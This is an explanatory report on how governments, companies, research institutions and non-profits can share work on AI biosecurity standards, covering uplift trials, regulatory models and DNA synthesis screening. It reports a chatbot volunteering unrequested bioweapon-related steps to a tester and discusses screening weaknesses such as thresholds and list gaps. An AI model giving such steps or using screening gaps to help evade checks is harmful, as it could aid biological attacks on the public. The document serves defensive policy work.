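# Public-private partnerships for AI biosecurity standards: how governments, companies, research institutions and civil society can share the work

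## What AI biosecurity standards cover and why no single party can apply them

An artificial intelligence (AI) biosecurity standard is a voluntary or binding requirement meant to keep AI from helping anyone cause biological harm, together with a way to tell whether people meet it. For example, a standard might require an AI company to test a new model for dangerous biological capabilities before release, or a DNA supplier to check each order and customer before shipping. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" to mean stopping people from making, obtaining or releasing harmful biological agents on purpose or without permission. Accidents in legitimate research fall under biosafety, a related field.

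The people who write these standards are concerned with two kinds of AI system. General-purpose AI models, such as Claude and GPT, handle many kinds of task, including biology. Most are large language models (LLMs), which respond to questions in ordinary language with an explanation, a plan or computer code. Developers train biological AI models on protein or genome sequences so that the models can predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, and Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, generates long stretches of genome.

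Which safeguards can work depends on the type of model. A company can train a general-purpose model to decline dangerous requests. Refusal is of little use in a biological model, which generally takes in a sequence rather than a request and, as Chan and colleagues point out, has no representation of what the user intends. Limiting its misuse therefore requires controlling the training data, restricting who can use the model or checking its output.

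AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools and carry out tasks in several steps, are beginning to connect the two kinds of system. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) tested agents built on seven leading models. Many scored at or near 80% when asked to name the right biological tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question was set in a realistic design scenario. The agents could also operate two such tools, though most did so inconsistently. Agents are thus starting to let non-specialists use software that once required a specialist, though the results are uneven and errors are frequent.

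### From an idea to a physical agent

Turning a biological idea into a physical agent involves four broad stages: finding information, settling on a design, obtaining the genetic material and doing the laboratory work. AI can help at every stage, and a different party can intervene at each one.

| Stage | Where a safeguard can sit | Who controls that point | What lies outside their view |
|---|---|---|---|
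| Information | Tests before release, limits on answers, monitoring of accounts | AI companies | What the user later buys or does in a laboratory |
| Design | Choice of training data, access rules, checks on generated sequences | Universities, institutes and companies that build biological models | Any copy that other people run on their own machines |
| Ordering of material | Checks on the sequence and the customer | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines | The conversation or design behind the order, and orders placed elsewhere |
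| Laboratory work | Approval of experiments, biosafety oversight, record-keeping | Laboratories, their parent institutions, funders and regulators | Work on premises that nobody supervises |

Control at the design stage is the easiest to lose. A developer can use managed access, giving a model, dataset or finding only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. That option disappears once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy), because nobody can then monitor use or withdraw permission. Open release is common. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

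The ordering stage has drawn the most attention from policymakers because it is where a digital sequence becomes a molecule. Nucleic acid synthesis is the manufacture of DNA or RNA to a specified sequence, by a commercial supplier or on a benchtop machine in the customer's laboratory. Synthesis screening means checking both the ordered sequence and the customer before making or shipping the material. Suppliers look for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the harm a pathogen or toxin does. They need a shared definition of that term to flag the same orders, and Chan and colleagues still list standardised definitions among the requirements for effective screening. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Benchtop machines complicate any such rule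 because an outside supplier may never see the sequence, so the check has to be built into the device.

### Why the parties need one another

As the table shows, no single party sees the whole path. An AI company may notice a worrying series of questions but not know whether the user ever ordered anything. A DNA supplier sees an order but not the reasoning that led to it. Neither has access to government intelligence about groups seeking biological weapons, and neither can compel a careless competitor to adopt the same checks. Governments have the intelligence and the legal authority, but they do not run the commercial models or fill the orders, and they depend on outside specialists for much of the biology.

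Many of those specialists work in universities, which also build biological models. Academic researchers therefore advise on the rules and are also developers whom the rules would bind. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Non-profits test models, bring competitors together and re-examine other people's findings, as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND did with the laboratory trial described below.

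Britain has begun to build an institution on this mutual dependence, a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind is to work with it and look to provide trusted access to its models. It also reports RAND's view that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI, and that protection needs several layers: restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. Companies can do much of the first three, but deterrence depends on investigation and punishment, which are the state's responsibility.

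### How much AI adds to the risk

How strict the safeguards should be depends partly on uplift, meaning how much better a person can do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that repeats a textbook therefore gives little uplift to someone who can already find the textbook online.

Chan and colleagues describe two early studies that found no significant benefit from using a language model. In an OpenAI study of 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a language model. Models' scores on written tests then rose quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in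 their own specialities. Experts find such questions hard, so a model can outperform them and still get most of the questions wrong. Chan and colleagues note that the leading model answered 43.8% of the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own fields.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that tried to measure the gap between answering biology questions and doing laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in an equipped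 laboratory on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Their target was a type of virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

Only 5.2% of participants with language models and 6.6% of those with the internet alone finished the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

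Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect on novices in 2025, but it cannot distinguish a modest effect from none. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates it saw, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core sequence.

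The result also left open why the models had helped so little. One possible explanation was that the main obstacle is laboratory skill, which text cannot supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the cloning task, which begins with a choice of materials and method that can be made entirely at a computer. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested other materials as well, and only 29 had a workable plan, based on what they used in their final attempt.

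Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% for 12 out of 56. Rodriguez and colleagues treat the 41% as an upper estimate because the people who arrived at a sound plan may have been more capable, and nobody can know how the others would have done with one. The recount does not change the comparison between the two groups, but it shifts part of the explanation from poor lab technique to bad advice, which developers can fix. According to the same analysis, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. It will take a repeat of the trial with current models to show whether novices would now do better in the lab.

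Other evidence supports this. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They warn against comparing that number directly with results from a physical laboratory. Automation may narrow the gap between computer tasks and laboratory work. In three experiments they describe, scripts written by an OpenAI model successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

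Specialists who have questioned the chatbots directly have been alarmed by the answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), relaying the *New York Times*, reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests models for AI companies, said one had volunteered steps he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. An expert can judge how good an answer is, but a transcript cannot show whether someone without that training could act on it.

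Sceptics emphasise that last point. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, not through any amount of reading. The trial gives this view some support, because both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch techniques, as more helpful than any single language model. Participants also faced fewer obstacles than they would in a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the separate steps into one project. On the other hand, more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some of the barrier may therefore be lower than the sceptics assume, with or without AI. However, Chan and colleagues write that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen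 that then worked in experiments.

Most of this argument concerns novices, who may not be the people who gain most. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology can ask sharper questions and spot wrong answers, that experts in adjacent fields can use AI to work in unfamiliar ones, and that an organised group can pool skills that a lone actor lacks. Insiders are a separate worry because they already have access and can get round many of the checks. A low uplift figure for undergraduates in 2025 is weak evidence about any of these people, so a standard that uses uplift as a trigger has to specify whose uplift it means and how often to remeasure it. This uncertainty matters more for some controls than others. Restrictions on a general-purpose model are hard to justify if the model adds little to a search engine, whereas a check on DNA orders applies to a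 dangerous order wherever the customer got the idea.

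## Deciding who sets, applies, checks and enforces a standard

No party sees the whole path from a biological idea to a physical agent, so the designers of a standard have to choose a form of partnership and then decide who does what within it. The forms differ mainly in how much the state does. Under self-regulation, an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules, and the state does not penalize violations. Under co-regulation, the state sets the aims and can enforce them, while private or expert bodies write or apply many of the detailed rules.

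### Five forms of partnership

An industry code involves the state least. It needs a group of companies small enough to agree, and each must have some reason to care how the others behave, such as a shared reputation. DNA suppliers have such a code through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members can change a code as soon as they agree to, but careless firms may never join, and members tend to keep only the rules that cost them little. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a standard work on how governments supervise business, argues that companies may be better able than governments to police company conduct without being more willing to do so. A voluntary programme stops violations that cost a company money and some that do not, but managers commonly ignore advice that would reduce long-term profits. Companies are especially likely to neglect expensive biosecurity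 safeguards because most of the harm from a misused model or DNA order would fall on outsiders.

In a voluntary agreement, a company makes promises to a government, often in return for money, expertise or intelligence. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab relies partly on such promises. The government needs officials who know enough to tell whether a company has kept them. The two sides can amend the terms quickly, but either can withdraw when a competitor pulls ahead or a new minister has other priorities. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the safeguards on the most advanced AI models as mostly voluntary.

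A funder can enforce a standard by paying only for work that meets it. This works only if the funder pays for much of the field and someone checks on the grantees. *Risky Business*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the example of the Bio Funders Compact, whose signatories commit to considering biosafety and biosecurity when they make decisions. A funder can change its terms at the next round of grants without waiting for legislation. However, those terms don't bind companies or laboratories that don't need the money, and a government can drop them as easily as it imposed them. For example, the US government introduced a policy for overseeing risky pathogen research in 2024 and quickly rescinded it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel studied that policy, drawing on a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety practitioners, the people who would have had to carry it out.

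The fourth form is a legal duty whose technical detail comes from a standards body. The legislature states what companies must achieve and what happens if they fail, and experts at the standards body write the specification. This form needs a regulator with powers of inspection, a standards body that both companies and the public trust, and a clear legal link between the two. The experts can update the specification without a new law, though they may still take years. The typical failure is a specification that suits the companies that could spare the most staff to help write it.

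Under a licensing system, nobody may carry out the activity until the state has approved the operator or its plans. In civil aviation, for example, an airline writes operating procedures before it flies a new route, including the altitude of approach and the survival equipment on board. The national authority approves the procedures and can punish any deviation. Licensing requires specialists who can judge each application and operators whom the state can find. The authority can change one operator's terms quickly, but creating the system takes legislation, and applications can pile up. Licensing fails when the authority approves plans it does not understand or when the activity moves out of its reach, which is an acute problem for biological AI models whose developers have already published the weights.

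### Making companies write rules that the state enforces

Designers can combine these forms, and Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the gentler ones work better with a tougher one in reserve. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, moves up through warnings and civil penalties to prosecution or the loss of a licence if a company refuses to cooperate, and returns to persuasion when the company complies. The regulator should need the sanction at the top less often if it is more severe. A second pyramid applies to whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and detailed government rules further up.

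The 2020 review *Responsive regulation in practice* describes soft measures as likely to work as long as the regulator is able and willing to impose the most severe penalty. A government that regards its leading AI companies as national assets may be unwilling to do so. Gradual escalation also depends on the regulator seeing minor violations and having time to respond. It offers less protection where the first serious violation could cause an epidemic.

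Ayres and Braithwaite place enforced self-regulation between self-regulation and detailed government rules. The state requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back, and public interest groups comment on the draft. The company then sets up an internal inspection group, and government inspectors check that it is independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

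The main attraction of having companies write their own rules is speed. When a new danger appears, every company has to revise its rules at once, and those willing to act need not wait for an agency to negotiate one text with the whole industry. This suits AI companies well, since their models and safeguards change several times a year. It suits small firms less well because they cannot afford their own inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that government inspect such firms directly, and that it could offer default rules for firms that do not want to write their own.

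They found working examples of each half of the model but no scheme that combined them. Under US mine-safety law, companies wrote plans for supporting mine roofs, and the government approved and enforced them. An official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence after the company failed to follow its plan and a roof fall killed a miner. The closest case for the other half was the Food and Drug Administration's rules for laboratories that test drugs, which require each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that reports violations to management, so that managers cannot plead ignorance.

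Tailored rules have a drawback in biosecurity. Ayres and Braithwaite defend them partly by citing the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that tightening a uniform standard can eventually worsen overall performance because more firms decide to risk the penalty. That reasoning suits pollution, where a large cut by one factory can make up for a small cut by another. But a strict DNA supplier cannot make up for a lax one, because customers it refuses can order from the lax one instead. Companies can reasonably differ in how they train staff or investigate an alert, but they need a common minimum for what they must catch.

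### When to regulate a company's planning

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a way to decide how much to leave to the company. A regulator can prescribe a technology, which works best when firms resemble one another and change slowly. It can set a result that firms must achieve, which works when the regulator can measure that result cheaply. Or it can require firms to analyse their risks and plan how to control them. This third approach, management-based regulation, makes most sense when firms vary and results are hard to measure.

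A standard that requires a particular result suits DNA screening better than AI development. An outside tester can check whether a DNA supplier flags a known set of sequences. AI systems differ between developers and change quickly, and nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented.

A firm that is required to write a plan may not carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that first decides whether to plan, at a cost C, and then whether to implement the plan, for a net gain or loss M. The firm cannot know M before planning, so it relies on an expected value, E(M). Without regulation, it plans if E(M) is greater than C and implements the plan if M is greater than zero. These two conditions give four cases.

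| Is planning worth its expected cost? | Does the plan pay once the firm knows M? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > C | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| No: E(M) < C | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| Yes: E(M) > C | No: M < 0 | Implementation |
| No: E(M) < C | No: M < 0 | Planning and implementation |

Massachusetts relied on the second case when it required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer think the fourth case is probably the most common, and biosecurity generally falls under it because the public is the main beneficiary.

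Enforcing implementation without also enforcing planning can discourage firms from planning. In one example, planning gives a firm a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million, so the expected gain is $100,000. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of finding a change that helps only the public and that the regulator would force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it would rather not plan. An AI company has a similar reason to avoid rigorous tests if a bad result would oblige it to delay a release. A standard that requires companies to act on test results therefore also needs to require testing, in enough detail that a company cannot comply by running easy tests.

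Too much detail removes the flexibility that justified the approach. Vague terms such as "appropriate" procedures leave inspectors little to enforce and make it easier for firms to win them over and exploit the wording. US food regulators have tried to address both problems by pairing a general binding rule with detailed guidance, which firms may depart from if they show that their alternative is equally safe.

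### Seven functions and who should perform them

Many arrangements of this kind put a third body between the state and the company. Political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal describe them with a regulator-intermediary-target model, in which the regulator sets requirements, the target must meet them, and the intermediary helps to interpret, apply or check them. In Massachusetts, the regulator was the state, the target was the factory, and the intermediary was a state-authorised planner who had to certify each plan. An intermediary can supply expertise that the regulator lacks, but it also has its own interests.

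The table below shows a proposed division of labour for biosecurity. "Research institutions" includes universities and public institutes, and "non-profits" includes standards bodies, independent testers and civil society groups.

| Function | Government | Companies | Research institutions | Non-profits | Reason for the main assignment | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Decides | Advise on cost | Advise on the science | Represent affected people | Government answers to the public and knows the threat intelligence | It also wants its AI and biotechnology industries to grow |
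| Write the detail | Approves | Explain their systems | Supply biologists | Convene experts and draft | No single party has all the knowledge | Companies may favour rules they already meet |
| Apply it | Covers its own laboratories | Cover their models and DNA orders | Cover their models, data and experiments | Cover any tools they run | Only the operator controls the system every day | Safeguards cost the operator money, time or users |
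| Test it | Runs tests that need secret information | Give access and fix faults | Supply specialists | Run independent tests | Testers should not judge their own safeguards | Testers may rely on the company for access or fees |
| Receive reports | Runs a protected channel | Report incidents | Report incidents | Pass warnings between competitors | Government can compare reports with intelligence and investigate | Companies may stay silent if a report can lead to a penalty |
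| Punish | Fines, prosecutes or withdraws licences | Block users | Discipline staff | Expel members or publicise failures | Only the state can compel someone who never agreed to the rules | Government may spare a company it depends on |
| Review | Amends the rules | Supply data | Study the results | Lead the review with academics | Reviewers should not have run the system | Reviewers may want funding from those they review |

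Companies should still check their own work before outsiders do. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite studied, three inspectors from the American parent company came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance notice. At another company, a quality manager slipped weak samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them. The outside tester's job is to establish whether companies carry out such internal checks honestly. This is third-party verification, a check by a body that neither wrote the safeguard nor operates it.

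Giving non-profits a formal role follows Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal for "tripartism", in which public interest groups join the regulator and the industry in the regulatory process. They hoped this would prevent regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* casts doubt on this, arguing that interest groups influence policy in more subtle and varied ways than the proposal allows for. A formal role is a weak safeguard unless the non-profit can disagree with AI companies without losing money or model access that it depends on.

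RAND has convened experts twice to work on safeguards and responsibilities, first with NTI in Paris in February 2025. About 25 people from government, industry and research attended that workshop. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, they proposed the World Health Organization and United Nations institutes as focal points for cooperation, asked government agencies and regulators to coordinate more closely, and wanted willing parties to start developing solutions without waiting for universal agreement. The proceedings, by Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), give researchers, policymakers and civil society a shared role in updating safeguards as risks change. Participants also supported "if-then" rules, which tie a measurable sign of danger to a response chosen in advance. Such a rule is much stronger if someone other than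 the developer can declare that a model has reached the threshold.

The second workshop, held with the organisation Helena in Washington in January 2026, brought together 22 AI researchers, industry leaders, biosecurity experts and others. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that small teams developed safeguards for different points in the chain of risk, including AI models, supply chains and gaps in governance. The teams also drew up preliminary roadmaps and responsibilities, and identified ways their proposals could fail. Both workshops produced the judgements of small expert groups, which do not show that a particular division of roles works.

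A separate RAND report in August 2026 set out nine measures. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report calls for safeguards from government, scientists, public health bodies and technology companies. Universities and research institutes would have to change more than drug companies, which already restrict much of their data for commercial reasons. Steph Guerra, the lead author, proposes tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets most vulnerable to misuse. The report also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, which gives health agencies a role before any outbreak.

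### What earlier partnerships had that biosecurity lacks

US financial regulation offers an early example of an industry body working under a public regulator. The National Association of Securities Dealers inspected its own members for violations of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Ayres and Braithwaite report that the association inspected 45% of its members in 1968, whereas the SEC inspected only 5.5% of non-member dealers in 1969. These figures measure the coverage of inspections, not their quality. Unlike a purely voluntary code, the arrangement also covered dealers who stayed out of the association, because they still came under the SEC.

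Food safety shows how a regulator can fall behind the companies it supervises. Inspectors could not see or smell microbes on meat, so from 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and keep records. It also tested products for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, which gave it a check on the companies' paperwork. But the department's inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the companies' plans, according to a 2002 finding by congressional auditors cited by Coglianese and Lazer. Adding inspectors would not have solved that problem, and a biosecurity agency without its own biologists and AI specialists would have the same one.

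International bodies face a trade-off between authority and speed. In 2024, NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* compared seven institutions as models for its own forum on AI and biology. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency with 193 member countries, produces technical standards. Each takes about two years, which NTI considers probably too slow for AI. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent foundation, develops practical tools but may have limited reach without official ties to the United Nations or similar bodies. The World Institute for Nuclear Security supports people who work with nuclear materials but sets no standards. NTI chose to start with an independent body and leave a move into the United Nations for later.

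Aviation also has a recognisable industry. NTI warns that it is harder to decide who should represent AI, and biotechnology has a similar problem. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US national security laboratory, that called for a trade association to represent private biotechnology companies. Without one, nobody can negotiate with a government on the industry's behalf, and an agreement with a few large firms leaves out the rest.

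Participants at the same workshop said that almost nobody works at the boundary between the public and private sectors, although they credited the national laboratories with making some connections. They also said that White House interest in biosecurity has repeatedly risen and fallen over nearly 30 years, and that the central coordinating office is among the bodies recently stood down. Companies have less reason to invest in a shared system if they expect the government's part in it to end after an election.

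Regulators of food and mines also learn from frequent failures. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, US health authorities linked unsafe food to about 5,000 deaths and 76 million illnesses a year, so a regulator could look for changes in those numbers. Biological attacks almost never happen, and according to Buchanan and colleagues, nobody has a good explanation for why. A year without an attack is therefore almost no evidence of whether a biosecurity standard works, and regulators have to rely on tests, audits and reports of near misses.

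## Writing and testing the standard for screening DNA orders

Synthesis screening is the oldest shared standard in AI biosecurity, and it predates the AI models that now worry policymakers. DNA suppliers began checking orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. Since then, companies, governments and non-profits have revised the rules several times. They have had to decide what counts as dangerous, how much detail to prescribe and how to tell whether a safeguard works, which are questions that come up in any technical standard.

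### How a supplier screens an order

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommends a procedure for screening DNA orders in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). When a university laboratory orders a gene, for example, the supplier confirms the customer's identity and checks the name against a US government list of people and organisations that face export restrictions. Screening software then divides the sequence into short stretches, called windows, and looks for the closest match to each one in a database of known sequences. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so the software also translates the order into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and searches again.

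The software flags the order if a window most closely matches a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. The industry's own protocol requires a human expert to review every such match. The supplier also asks the customer for evidence of a legitimate use, such as a research plan, an institution's approval, earlier publications or the name of a biosafety officer. Customers who know they are ordering a sequence of concern can send this evidence with the order. Delays are noticeable because delivery is normally fast. The non-profit Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) reports in *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) that suppliers in many parts of the world deliver short pieces of DNA within 24 hours and gene-length pieces in about a week.

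If the evidence resolves the concern, the supplier makes and ships the DNA. Otherwise, HHS advises the supplier to refuse the order and contact the FBI. The supplier should keep records for at least three years, or eight if that is not too burdensome. The records should include matches that turned out to be acceptable and the reasons for each final decision, so that an auditor can examine approvals as well as refusals.

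### Who wrote the rules

Private companies wrote the first tools. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the supplier Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try Blackwatch, a program from the Seattle firm Craic Computing. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that Blackwatch compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regards as severe threats and controls by law. Blue Heron did not have to send customers' sequences to an outside database, which might have exposed confidential designs.

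Suppliers began to organise in 2006, after a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer, partly to reduce misuse and partly to head off laws they thought badly drafted. A 2004 act of Congress, for example, had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a serious crime but defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus used in the vaccine. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

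By 2009 the industry was divided over how much of the screening human experts should do. A group of German firms, the International Association Synthetic Biology, had drafted a code under which experts examined the closest match to each order. Two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a list of worrying sequences. Critics objected that this was weaker than what many firms already did, and their criticism led its backers to withdraw it within a few months, even though price competition favoured it. That November the German group finalised its code, while GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other suppliers to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol also required expert review.

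HHS published draft guidance eight days after the IGSC launched and the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), the following October. This was the first such guidance from a national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Epstein and colleagues report that officials preferred voluntary guidance to legislation because they could update it as the science changed and would not have to build a new regulatory system.

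The industry protocol has changed more often than the government guidance. The IGSC issued new versions in 2017, 2020 and 2024, and since 2017 it has required annual updates to its shared database of regulated pathogens. HHS began reviewing its 2010 guidance in 2018, let the review lapse, restarted it in 2020 and finished in 2023. The IGSC is also stricter on some points, such as requiring its members to keep every gene-screening result for eight years. However, the HHS revision greatly widened the guidance's scope. The 2010 version addressed only suppliers of double-stranded DNA, whereas the 2023 version also covers suppliers of RNA and single-stranded DNA, makers of benchtop machines, resellers and the laboratories that use the material.

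In March 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, an international standard for the production and quality control of synthetic genes. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) note in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening* that it includes provisions on sequence screening. A buyer in any country can cite an ISO standard in a contract, whereas HHS built its guidance around US lists of regulated organisms.

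Suppliers can use free screening software to follow these documents. Options include the Common Mechanism, an open-source program from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), and SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019. SecureDNA compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, which protects customers' designs and stops anyone from mining the database for dangerous sequences. EBRC works on the standards, and in a June 2025 comment on US policy it suggested ways to assess screening and argued for regular updates.

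### False alarms and missed sequences

Screening software can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a harmless sequence, which is a false positive, or clear a sequence of concern, which is a false negative. Developers usually have to set a threshold, such as how closely an order must resemble a known pathogen sequence before the software flags it. The invented figures below show how the results for a batch of 1,000 sequences, 10 of them of concern, change as a developer lowers the threshold.

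| Resemblance needed for a flag | Sequences of concern caught | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Medium | 9 | 1 | 40 |
| Low | 10 | 0 | 200 |

At the lowest threshold, experts have to examine 210 flags to find the 10 that matter. Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues (2024) warn in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* that false positives cost money and tire reviewers, who may then clear a dangerous sequence by accident. Beyond some point, a more sensitive program could therefore make the whole procedure less safe. To reduce false positives and missed threats at the same time, developers need a better way to tell dangerous sequences from harmless ones.

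Dangerous orders are rare, which makes the problem worse. Gemler and colleagues tested a tool, UltraQUICK, that wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless sequences and missed 2.0% of sequences of concern. Suppose a supplier received 10,000 sequences, including 10 of concern. At those rates, the tool would raise about 540 false alarms and correctly flag about 10 sequences, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Error rates on real orders may differ, but false alarms will outnumber correct flags as long as dangerous sequences are very rare.

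Developers disagree about where to set the threshold for flagging a sequence. According to Wheeler and colleagues, some flag any sequence that meaningfully resembles a regulated one. Others flag a sequence only if its closest match is a regulated pathogen and they cannot confidently rule out a legal restriction. The threshold also depends on the business model, because a company that sells vast numbers of short DNA pieces at low margins can tolerate fewer flags than one that makes a few expensive genes.

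### Choosing what the standard requires

The minimum sequence length to screen for depends partly on how many false positives are acceptable. HHS's 2009 draft covered double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs, the paired units of the molecule. Some commenters said 200 was too short, and others called it arbitrary. Epstein and colleagues report that HHS agreed it was arbitrary. The final 2010 guidance asked suppliers to screen double-stranded orders of any length, but they still only had to be able to detect sequences of concern of at least 200 base pairs within those orders. In 2023 HHS recommended lowering that minimum to 50 nucleotides, the single units of DNA or RNA, by October 2026.

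Laboratories have become better at joining short pieces of DNA into long ones, which is a reason to shorten the window, but short sequences are more likely to match something by chance. Gemler and colleagues report that going from 200 to 50 nucleotides raised the rate of flags by about 2%, which could mean tens of thousands of flagged sequences in a single large order of short fragments. They would rather have software judge the order as a whole, checking how much of a dangerous gene or genome the fragments cover and whether they fit together. For example, 1,000 flagged fragments from one gene of the COVID-19 virus may belong to a harmless study of mutations, whereas fragments that cover nearly the whole genome deserve a closer look.

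Drafters also have to choose whether to list organisms or define dangerous sequences by their function. HHS used lists in 2010. A list spares companies from deciding for themselves what is dangerous. It also fits existing law, since it would be odd to restrict the DNA of a microbe that people can legally acquire whole. But lists are too broad, because dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, and also too narrow, because an unlisted organism can still be a source of danger. For example, in 2018 Canadian researchers published the synthesis of horsepox virus, which is unregulated but closely related to the smallpox virus.

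A definition by function covers any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it comes from. This suits AI-designed sequences better because they may not closely match any organism. HHS declined to adopt such a definition in 2010 because nobody could yet write objective criteria for it. The US National Academies had concluded that year that scientists could not predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. The 2023 guidance combines the two approaches, recommending that suppliers screen for regulated organisms now and add harmful sequences from other organisms as soon as practical. A 2024 White House framework initially used function to narrow the list, covering only those genes from regulated organisms that are known to contribute to harm. It was due to extend to unregulated organisms in 2026.

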